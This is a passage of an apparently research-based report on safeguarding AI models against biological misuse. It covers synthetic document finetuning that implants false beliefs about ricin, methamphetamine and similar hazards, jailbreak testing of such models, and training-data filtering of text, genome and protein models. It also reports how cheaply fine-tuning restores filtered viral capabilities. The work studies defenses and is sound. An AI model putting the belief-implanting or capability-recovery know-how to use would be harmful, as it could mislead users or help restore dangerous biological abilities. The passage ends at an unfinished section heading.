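The main technique is synthetic document training, or synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of texts that treat a false claim as common knowledge, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a post from Anthropic's alignment team, describe four steps:

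1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, for example one where bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F.
2. Break the description down into key facts.
3. For each fact, list the kinds of documents that might mention it, and plan specific ones.
4. Write the documents, then revise them to make them realistic and consistent with the description.

The team usually trained on 40,000 such documents. Variety matters as well as number. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models apply a claim more widely after training on diverse documents than on paraphrases of the description. The technique also works for content that isn't false. For example, Anthropic uses it to train Claude on documents that fit Claude's constitution, a statement of how the model should behave.

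### Four dangerous topics

Wang and colleagues tested falsification on four topics: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail and breaking into a maximum-security biology laboratory. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on false information about these topics. They then gave it a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) containing 400 examples.

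The jailbroken model almost always gave the false information. One answer described a Molotov cocktail made from orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves. An automated jailbreak that failed on the original model worked on the trained ones, but they gave the false information every time.

The side effects were small. A score for refusing harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.90, and the models trained on false ricin and methamphetamine instructions did no worse on college chemistry questions.

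These tests measure a model's outputs, but the correct instructions may still be in its weights. Wang and colleagues found that training on unrelated mathematics did not weaken implanted claims, but they do not report testing whether training on the correct facts would.

### The corrupted biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues cite this success as a reason to try falsification on a much larger scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their collection of threat-related biology papers in two ways:

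- **Weak corruption** replaced numbers, technical terms and names with plausible but wrong ones. It left common knowledge intact, so that a non-expert would notice nothing odd.
- **Strong corruption** kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the information about it with high-school material on the parts of a cell. The instructions asked for a somewhat nonsensical result.

According to the paper, the researchers mixed these texts into the last phase of training, in addition to using the strong filter. The notes on O'Brien and colleagues' released models instead describe fine-tuning after training, so it is unclear how much other text was mixed in with the falsehoods.

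The corrupted papers seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real subject later, at least on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, adding them worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

The paper charts these scores without giving exact figures, but filtering alone had left little room for improvement. The strong-filter model was already no better than guessing when the researchers scored each answer separately, and only about ten points above guessing on the harder multiple-choice questions. Small differences on those questions mean little, because the paper reports 34.7% for this model while EleutherAI's page about the released models, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, reports 35.4%.

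A similar experiment on unwanted behaviour also failed. O'Brien and colleagues trained the two models with 1.7 billion weights on answers that complied with harmful requests but gave wrong instructions. They scored each model on whether it complied and how correct and specific its answers were. Without any jailbreak, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for the unfiltered model and from 0.00 to 0.27 for the filtered one. The training had probably taught the models to comply, and the wrong instructions did not offset this.

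### Why the corrupted papers may have failed

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the false papers still made the models familiar with biology, which helped them guess. This is plausible, especially for weak corruption, which deliberately kept the basic biology correct. If so, guessing should help most when a model sees all four answers together, and scores should have risen more in that format than when the researchers scored each answer separately. The paper does not discuss whether this happened.

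The second explanation is that the falsehoods were inconsistent with each other. Claude rewrote each passage separately, so two papers about the same virus could end up with different false values. In synthetic document training, by contrast, all the documents follow the same description.

A bug in the work of Wang and colleagues provides some evidence for this. The model that wrote their first drafts had not received the description, so the drafts were sometimes inconsistent. Revising them against the description greatly strengthened the implanted claims, and the trained model accepted some claims only when the drafts had been revised. Once the team fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Krestnikov's experiments on mathematics suggest the same, since models came to prefer the truth over random errors but not over errors that followed one consistent rule.

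The voting model from the section on junk text shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 corrupted papers mention the same temperature, and an attacker later adds 100 papers with the correct one. If all the corrupted papers give the same wrong temperature, it gets 91% of the vote and the correct one gets 9%. If they divide evenly among 20 wrong temperatures, each gets less than 5%, and the correct one comes first with 9%. The voting model doesn't account for the order of training, which probably favours the attacker because the correct papers come last.

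The benchmark may also have understated how well the method worked, because the false claim the model learned will usually not be among a question's four answers. A model that fully accepted the claim would still have to choose one of the four, and it might choose the correct one because its vocabulary was familiar. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model answer freely and checking whether it gave the true or the false version.

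### How firmly models hold false claims

Researchers in this field say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many situations. Slocum and colleagues tested for such belief with 24 false claims, usually training Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time. Each training set contained 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

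The indirect tests never mentioned the claim. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. It generally applied false claims in such tasks, but less reliably in practical tasks when the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

The researchers then challenged the claims directly. They told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The table summarises the results by type of claim. The last column shows whether a simple classifier could tell the false claims from true facts using the model's internal features.

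| Type of claim | Example | When challenged | Classifier could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
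| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | Yes |

The gravity example shows that a model can apply a false claim in one context and reject it in another. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed a model the true and false versions of a claim and asked which was more likely to be true. The less plausible the false version was, the more often the model chose the true one.

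The classifier results are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues point out that synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The classifier may have detected traces of that style, in which case its results are weak evidence about whether the model rejects the claim.

Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. But the test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself. Newer models can reason productively for much longer, so they might find contradictions that Qwen3-32B missed.

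Teaching a model each false claim separately takes a lot of text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested a way to avoid this by training a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. When challenged, that model abandoned false facts more readily than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact. At 10,000 documents per fact, falsifying 1,000 facts would take 10 million documents, compared with 410 million in the whole pretraining set for *Deep Ignorance*. A single description that covers many related facts could lower the number.

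### Close to the truth or far from it

Developers who want to falsify a subject seem to face a dilemma, because false claims close to the truth may teach the model the surrounding subject, while claims far from the truth may conflict with what the model has already learned.

The first half of the dilemma looks serious. Suppose a bread recipe gives the wrong yeast quantity, rising time and oven temperature. A reader still learns that bread needs yeast, has to rise and goes into an oven, and also learns which three numbers to look up. Wang and colleagues list such cross-checking by malicious users as an open question. In Tripuraneni and Jordan's terms, the false recipe improves the representation h and spoils only the function f, which further training can then correct from fewer examples. This might be why weak corruption slowed later learning so little.

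Whether a model learns a false claim depends less on how far the claim is from the truth than on how much of the model's other knowledge contradicts it. The model learned a Molotov cocktail recipe that used orange juice, which is far from the real ingredients. An inverse cube law for gravity, by contrast, conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits and falling objects. A temperature that appears in only a few specialist papers is connected to much less of that knowledge, so a false value should be easier to teach, as subtle technical errors and false recent events are. A filtered model hasn't seen those papers, so it should learn a false value about as easily as a false report about last week's news.

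A claim can therefore be far from the truth and still fit what the model has learned. But it also has to convince the user. Someone with bad intentions would probably notice that orange juice doesn't burn and look elsewhere. The most useful false claims would meet both conditions without revealing how the real procedure works, and writing thousands of them takes considerable expertise.

The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues only partly tests the dilemma. Weak corruption stayed fairly close to the truth, strong corruption moved far from it, and neither clearly beat filtering. But strong corruption was also close to nonsense, so its failure is little evidence about false claims that are far from the truth but make sense. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would train a filtered model on one coherent false account of a subject, ask it open questions, and count how many true papers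 it needs to recover.

The technique's success also suggests that falsification could be undone. If 40,000 documents can replace a true belief from pretraining with a false one, a similar number of true documents could presumably reverse the change. Fewer might be enough, because the truth fits better with everything else the model has learned. The attacker would still have to find or write those documents, as with a filtered model.

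Falsification may have an advantage over filtering when the user supplies the truth in the prompt, because filtering offers no protection in that case. When Wang and colleagues gave trained models a description of the true facts, the models mostly picked the true version in multiple-choice questions that offered both, but still often gave the false one in open answers. The claims were about news, baking and science, so the result may not carry over to a long technical document about a hazardous subject.

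### Costs for legitimate users

A filtered model that lacks a fact may guess or reply that it doesn't know, whereas a model trained on a false replacement has learned a specific wrong answer. In Slocum and colleagues' debates, trained models often defended the false claim with details from the invented world. A laboratory worker who asks how to make a sample safe could receive a wrong temperature with a convincing explanation. The worker would have no reason to doubt the answer, and following it could hurt someone.

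The damage may also spread beyond the chosen subject. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer relying on such tests would miss the problem. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on political conversations had less effect on answers to related questions as the questions got further from the original topics, but it still changed how models handled other tasks.

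Wang and colleagues recommend caution outside research. They suggest that a developer who trains false facts into a widely used model should tell the model about the training and announce the decision publicly, without necessarily revealing which facts are false. After an announcement, vaccine researchers would know not to rely on the model for the affected subject, but so would anyone hoping to misuse it.

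## Genome and protein models trained without viral sequences

Some developers of biological AI models, which learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of text, also filter their training data. Leaving out viral sequences makes these models worse at tasks that involve viruses, but further training on such sequences restores much of the missing ability. Most viral sequences are already public.

### What a sequence model predicts

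DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a string of 20 kinds of amino acid. Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, learns by predicting the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, learns by filling in hidden amino acids. Neither method needs labeled data. Developers can then fine-tune a genome model for specific tasks, such as finding the regions that control genes, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains.

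Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Here n is the length of the sequence and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter at position i. A model that always gives the correct letter a probability of ½ has a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction gives 1, guessing among the four DNA letters gives 4, and guessing among 20 amino acids gives 20.

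The same probabilities can help predict a mutation's effect. If a model assigns a much lower probability to a mutated protein than to the original, the mutation is more likely to be harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. Researchers rank many mutations this way and use Spearman's correlation ρ to compare the ranking with one based on laboratory measurements. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

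### What the developers left out

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes two versions of Evo 2, one with 7 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion DNA letters and one with 40 billion weights trained on 9.3 trillion. The training data excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) but included phages, which infect bacteria. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers as saying they wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people.

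The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which covers the open version of the protein design model ESM3, states that the model's makers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

Both models did badly on viruses at release. Evo 2 had high perplexity on viruses that infect eukaryotes, and Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations in human viruses. It was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post published a year after the first release, describes the model's attempts at proteins from pathogenic viruses as "effectively random". The filter noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus benchmarks but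 did little harm elsewhere.

The Evo 2 results don't show how much of the weakness came from the filter. Nobody has released a version of Evo 2 trained on the missing viral sequences, and some of these tasks may be hard for any model of this kind.

### Further training on Evo 2

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a benchmark called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2. It has three tests:

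- **Sequence modelling** measures perplexity on more than 10 million sequences from viruses found in humans.
- **Mutation effects** compares the model's rankings with 16 sets of laboratory measurements, which cover about 156,000 mutations in human viruses.
- **Virulence** tests whether the model's features help predict how deadly 369 influenza A samples were to mice.

In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all but one species in a genus, a group of closely related species. Within 50 steps, perplexity on the missing species fell to the level of harmless sequences from the original training data. This took less than an hour on one H100, a common data-centre chip. The result was the same for a papillomavirus and a herpesvirus.

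Transfer between genera was much weaker. When the researchers held out a whole genus of papillomaviruses, perplexity on that genus fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps and stayed above that of the harmless sequences. For a held-out genus of herpesviruses, perplexity did not fall significantly even after 2,000 steps. Filtering out a single species would therefore achieve very little, while filtering out whole families would leave fewer useful relatives in the data.

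Fine-tuning also improved the predictions of mutation effects. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took about 29 hours on one chip. That is close to the result for ESM-2, whose training data included viruses. But ESM-2 is a weak baseline, because it does worse on viral proteins than several other protein models.

Black and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a control. They fine-tuned one copy of the same Evo 2 model on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and another copy on phage genomes. The table gives the median perplexity.

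| Model | The 110 training genomes | 12 other human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 as released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The released model was barely better than guessing, which gives a perplexity of 4. Fine-tuning helped greatly on the genomes the model had trained on but only slightly on new ones, so much of the improvement was probably memorisation. On the 12 new genomes, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

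They also tested whether the models could tell which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The released model and the phage version did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while EVEscape, a specialised tool, scored 0.8. The 110 genomes may have included other coronaviruses, which would make the test easier than one on an entirely unfamiliar virus.

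Both experiments show that fine-tuning can improve a filtered model. They can't show how much of the performance lost to filtering it restores, since there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with.

### Signals in the untouched model

A model's features can contain information that does not appear in its output. To look for it, researchers use a linear probe, a simple formula that makes a prediction from the features:

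ŷ = w·h(x) + b

They fit w and b to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. In Tripuraneni and Jordan's terms, a probe learns f while h stays fixed.

Wei and colleagues used 5,600 labelled mutations to train a probe that predicts mutation effects, then tested it on about 148,500 others. Using features from Evo 2 without fine-tuning, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159, which was comparable to ESM-2 and almost as high as after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. They conclude that the model's hidden layers already contained the knowledge.

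The comparison is somewhat unfair to ESM-2, because the probe learned from labelled viral mutations and ESM-2 had none. The probe was also tested on mutations from the same sets of measurements it was trained on. Wei and colleagues made a better comparison by applying the same procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did 53% better than Llama, whose correlation was therefore about 0.10, so the labels and the probe account for roughly two thirds of Evo 2's score. The remaining third is better evidence of what Evo 2 had learned from other organisms.

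For virulence, a probe trained on only 37 influenza samples reached a correlation of 0.46 on the other 332, compared with about 0.26 for Llama. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the measurements. Some test samples may have been close relatives of the training samples, and the probe could then have done well by recognising the lineage. Wei and colleagues argue that the ability to generalise to new samples is what matters for risk, whatever features make it possible.

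Fine-tuning on influenza sequences sharply reduced perplexity but raised the best virulence correlation by only 5%. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well a model's features predict virulence.

Defenders can also use probes. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) trained them on Evo 2's features to detect antimicrobial resistance in mixed genetic material from many organisms (*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*).

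### Protein models with and without viruses

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, provides the comparison missing for Evo 2. The researchers trained 23 models from scratch with the ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens (amino acids). Some used the full collection of almost 50 million proteins, and the others used one of four filtered versions.

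| Filter | What it removes | Proteins removed | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77 |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88 |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26 |
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11 |

For the largest size, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

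The next table shows how much worse the filtered models were on viruses than unfiltered models of the same size. Perplexity in the table is calculated from the study's reported average of −ln p. The last column shows the change in Spearman's correlation for mutation effects.

| Weights | Rise in perplexity, tier 1 (%) | Rise in perplexity, tier 0 (%) | Mutation effects, tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
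| 8 million | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 1.9 | 2.0 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 7.7 | 9.0 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 13 | 17 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 19 | 30 | −0.124 |

The filter reduced performance on viruses more in larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster on viruses as they grew. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral mutation effects rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with the tier 1 filter. The filter changed perplexity on non-viral proteins by less than 1% at every size.

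Another test used probes to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The probes were trained on non-viral proteins, so the labels contained nothing about viruses. In the model with 3 billion weights, tier 1 lowered the probes' precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised it on non-viral proteins. The filter therefore removed some information from the model's internal features, but little of the information about protein structure.

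### What recovery costs

To test how long the filter lasts, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins for up to 5,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens. They counted a model as recovered once it matched or beat the unfiltered model of the same size on a given measure. They usually checked every 500 steps, so the results are ranges. The table gives the computation needed for recovery in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations).

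| Weights | Sequence prediction | Mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

Recovery became more expensive with size, but even the highest figure corresponds to only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79 at the researchers' assumed price. This cost excludes finding and preparing the data, which they consider a small task for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

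Recovery could take more computation for larger models because they may need more data and because they use more computation per token. The study reports that they need more data because the filter leaves them further behind, even though they improve faster with each step. The need for more data is clear up to 650 million weights. However, a model with 3 billion weights uses about 4.1 times as much computation per token as one with 650 million. Dividing the larger model's range for sequence prediction, 14–24, by 4.1 gives 3.4–5.9, which overlaps with the smaller model's 4.1–4.6. The largest model may therefore have needed no more data than the second largest for sequence prediction, though it did need more for mutation effects.

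The main figures for sequence prediction cover phages and unclassified viruses, the group on which performance took longest to recover. At 650 million weights, performance on proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens recovered after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of training. Performance on influenza A and the other human viruses had recovered by the first check, at no more than 0.6 exaFLOPs. The main figures therefore overstate the compute needed for the viruses that matter most for safety.

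After fine-tuning, the models still scored below the unfiltered model on some individual sets of mutation measurements, by up to 0.136, and they had become slightly worse on non-viral proteins. But when the researchers trained the recovered 3-billion-weight model further on laboratory measurements, it scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on new viral tests.

The models all have the same design, and each was trained once, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have made the filter look more effective.

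### Retroviruses

Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, supplied only 18% of the viral test proteins but accounted for about 77% of the decline in sequence prediction that filtering caused in the 3-billion-weight tier 1 model. The unfiltered model had predicted this family unusually well, with a perplexity of about 2.9, compared with 5.2 for the next best family, so its performance there had more room to fall.

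Mutation effects showed a similar pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six sets of measurements from retroviruses and, by subtraction, by an average of about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviruses were the only viral family for which the researchers could be confident of any decline.

Retroviruses could therefore have determined the estimated cost of recovery as well. To check, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without any retroviruses and measured recovery on the other families. The cost was comparable at every model size, including 3 billion weights, so retroviruses do not explain why it is low. They do affect the average damage from filtering, which would probably have looked much smaller in a test set with few of them.

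### How related sequences fill the gap

In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 genome and RNA models on viruses. In one set of tests, they trained a small classifier on each model's features to predict a virus's taxonomy and the type of organism it infects. The test viruses came from genera missing from the classifier's training data. The table shows some of the scores, which weight every class equally and have a maximum of 100.

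| Method | Viruses in pretraining | Family tree | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 84.6 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | None | 69.9 | 80.7 |
| Evo 2 40B | Phages only | 58.5 | 81.3 |
| Genos-10B | None | 18.1 | 56.5 |
| BiLSTM, a simple network | No pretraining | 66.1 | 84.4 |
| BLAST, a search for similar sequences | No pretraining | 47.7 | 92.5 |

AIDO.DNA-7B did almost as well as a model trained on many viruses. Ye and colleagues suggest that AIDO.DNA-7B learned from viral remnants in the genomes of other organisms. Some viruses insert their genes into a host's DNA, and if this happens in a cell that gives rise to offspring, later generations inherit the viral genes. A filter that removes everything labelled as a virus leaves these inherited sequences in the data.

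The benchmark does not test this explanation, and there is reason to be cautious about it. The simple network, which learned only from the labelled viruses, scored less than four points below AIDO.DNA-7B on the family tree, so much of what these tests require can evidently be learned from the labels alone.

The protein study provides more direct evidence, because tier 0 removes the similar non-viral proteins that tier 1 leaves in. In the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity rose by 19% with these proteins left in and by 30% with them removed. Removing them made no measurable difference for the two smallest models. The larger models had apparently learned about viruses from these similar proteins. Some of the proteins may come from remnants of old infections and others from genes that viruses took from their hosts, but the study does not separate the two.

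Broad training data seems to matter more than size for this kind of transfer. Genos-10B, which specialises in human genomes, is larger than AIDO.DNA-7B but scored far lower. Ye and colleagues also trained a small model with 436,000 weights on a mixture of human, multi-species and viral DNA. It averaged 39.3 on classification, compared with 23.5 for a larger model with the same type of architecture, a gain of 67.5%. They credit the diversity of the data, but almost a quarter of the mixture was viral, so the gain also supports the filters' premise that viral data makes a model better at viral tasks.

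Related sequences can substitute for missing ones because all proteins follow the same physical rules and many share ancestors. A model can learn from bacterial and animal proteins which amino acids can replace each other without disrupting a protein's shape, then apply this to a viral protein. Training on other organisms therefore supplies much of the representation h introduced earlier. A fact missing from text, such as a temperature that only one paper reports, may have no such substitute.

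Partial knowledge also improves scores on these tests. A slightly better guess at each amino acid lowers perplexity, and a weak tendency to correctly rank harmful mutations raises the correlation. By contrast, a laboratory procedure may fail if one step is wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest tier 0 protein model on measured mutation effects from non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a second set of viral tests, the same fine-tuning closed only 33% of the gap.

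A model learns less about a virus from its more distant relatives. In the protein models with 650 million weights, removing some virus families had little effect on the others, so the families had contributed little to the models' knowledge of one another. Transfer between genera was also weak in Evo 2.

The contrast with filtered text is smaller in computing costs alone. The protein researchers estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, although the filtered text models had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones when it ended. The data differ more, because viral sequences are mostly public and already in the form the model needs.

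### Predicting is not designing

None of these scores measures whether a model could help someone create a dangerous virus. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call a correlation of about 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse. According to the protein study, its measures are proxies, and no benchmark yet connects them to biological risk.

The released models are also poor at writing viral genes. Ye and colleagues gave them the start of a gene and checked whether the continuation had the basic form of a protein-coding sequence. The best model, Evo 2 40B, succeeded for only 1.4% of short genes and 0.05% of long ones. Of 1,143 generated proteins, 22 had a predicted structure that broadly matched the natural one.

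But the models in these tests had not been fine-tuned on human viruses, and fine-tuning can greatly affect design. The Arc Institute reports that a version of Evo 2 fine-tuned on phage genomes produced 285 designs for a small phage, of which 16 worked in the laboratory. Evo 2's original training data already included phages, so the result does not show that fine-tuning could do the same for viruses the filter removed.

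Black and colleagues argue that average scores may be the wrong measure. A vaccine developer needs a design that works reliably, whereas a malicious user can tolerate many failures. A model with poor perplexity that occasionally produces something new and viable might then be more dangerous than one that predicts known viruses well. This is a good reason not to treat low scores as proof of safety, but it is not evidence that any of these models can produce such designs.

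Specialised tools also limit what a filter on a general model can achieve. EVEscape predicted immune escape much better than the fine-tuned Evo 2 did, so withholding viral data from Evo 2 would not stop people from predicting it. But a fine-tuned general model could be useful for many tasks that have no specialised tool.

### Restricting access to the data

If fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, another option is to make the data it requires harder to obtain. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would remain unrestricted at level 0. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the higher levels cover data that connects viruses to properties such as transmissibility and immune evasion. Level 4 is for data on variants that belong to families likely to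 cause human pandemics and have such properties to a greater degree than known natural viruses.

For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would run their code there and could take out only results that had passed a check. They could not export the weights of any model they trained on highly hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a major outbreak, when rapid sharing can save lives.

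The proposal assumes that a model needs closely related data to learn an ability. The protein study supports this for sequence prediction, since models learned little about one virus family from the others. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the framework would need revision if models could infer properties such as virulence from sequences alone, and the influenza probe is weak evidence that they might.

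The restrictions would apply mainly to newly created data. They could limit access to future measurements of what particular mutations do, but they could not recall the public sequences that restored the filtered protein models. They also would not cover every dataset. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that companies and governments may hold biological data that outsiders cannot inspect, which makes it hard to judge what a model trained on that data could do.

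## Whether filtering gets stronger or weaker as models grow

In the protein models, filtering left a wider gap in larger models, although closing the gap still took little compute. For language models, the main evidence on model size comes from filtering out medical knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure.

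### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page. If an article about irrigation contains two sentences about cholera, the developer has to either discard the entire article or keep those sentences in the training data. Models can learn from such short passages. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

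They therefore filtered individual tokens, in two ways:

- Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens as context, but training never corrects its predictions of them.
- Removal also puts a placeholder where each medical token stood, so the model never sees it.

Masking keeps the sentences coherent, but the model might still learn something about medical words by reading them.

Token-level labels are rare, so the researchers made their own. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of about 600 medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole training set. The classifier uses the text on both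 sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computing.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million weights and removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When the two methods did equal damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, token filtering did less damage to their knowledge of biology.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. On health questions that people often type into search engines, a language model acting as judge found the filtered models' answers much worse, with correctness down by a factor of 10 to 20. For example, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

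### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

S = C / C₀

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation needed to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the models with 1.8 billion weights, S was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. S was lower for smaller models with both methods, which is the basis for the claim that filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

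The slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because the researchers increased the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. At a slowdown of 30, an unfiltered model with about 330 million weights would match the document-filtered one on medical text. At a slowdown of 7,000, the unfiltered model would need only about 21 million weights.

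A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model smaller than any in the main series, because training the largest finished model, with 1.8 billion weights, takes only about 870 times as much computation as training the smallest, with 61 million. The estimate must rely on something below that range, such as smaller models, unfinished training runs or a curve extended past the smallest model. The exact number is therefore less certain than the large difference between the two kinds of filter.

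The measure also depends on vocabulary. A model that was never trained to produce the word "catheter" will give it a tiny probability, even when it processes the rest of the sentence correctly, and this alone raises the loss. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours masking for this reason, so they added the exams. *Beyond Data Filtering* addresses this in one experiment by adjusting the model's overall tendency to produce each token before measuring the loss. A similar adjustment would probably lower the figure of 7,000.

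The evidence that filtering has a larger effect on larger models comes from how well the models predict medical text. The exams don't show whether the effect grows with size, because Rathi and Radford report results on them for only one size. Smaller models did too badly on the exams even when trained on unfiltered data.

### Relative protection and absolute knowledge

A growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. An invented example shows why. Suppose the learnable part of the loss on a hazardous subject, meaning the part that more training can remove, falls as C^−0.10 without a filter and as C^−0.05 with one. C is in arbitrary units. An unfiltered model matches the filtered one when

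C₀^−0.10 = C^−0.05, so C₀ = C^0.5 and S = C / C₀ = C^0.5

| Computation C | Loss without filter | Loss with filter | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.40 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.16 | 0.40 | 10,000 |

The slowdown grows tenfold from each row to the next, but the filtered model also keeps getting better at the subject. If a model becomes dangerous at a loss of 0.40, the unfiltered model reaches that point with 10⁴ units of computation and the filtered one with 10⁸. The filter therefore delays the danger by four years for a developer whose computation grows tenfold each year.

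Rathi and Radford report that filtered models have smaller scaling exponents on medicine, which suggests that they still learn it as they grow, but more slowly. The curve might flatten at larger sizes, though, because some facts can't be inferred from the remaining text. In that case, the slowdown would grow without limit while the model's knowledge stayed capped. The models span a factor of 30 in size, which is too narrow a range to show whether the curve will flatten.

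The danger threshold of 0.40 is also a simplification, because an average loss doesn't show exactly when a model becomes useful to an attacker.

### Recovery in larger models

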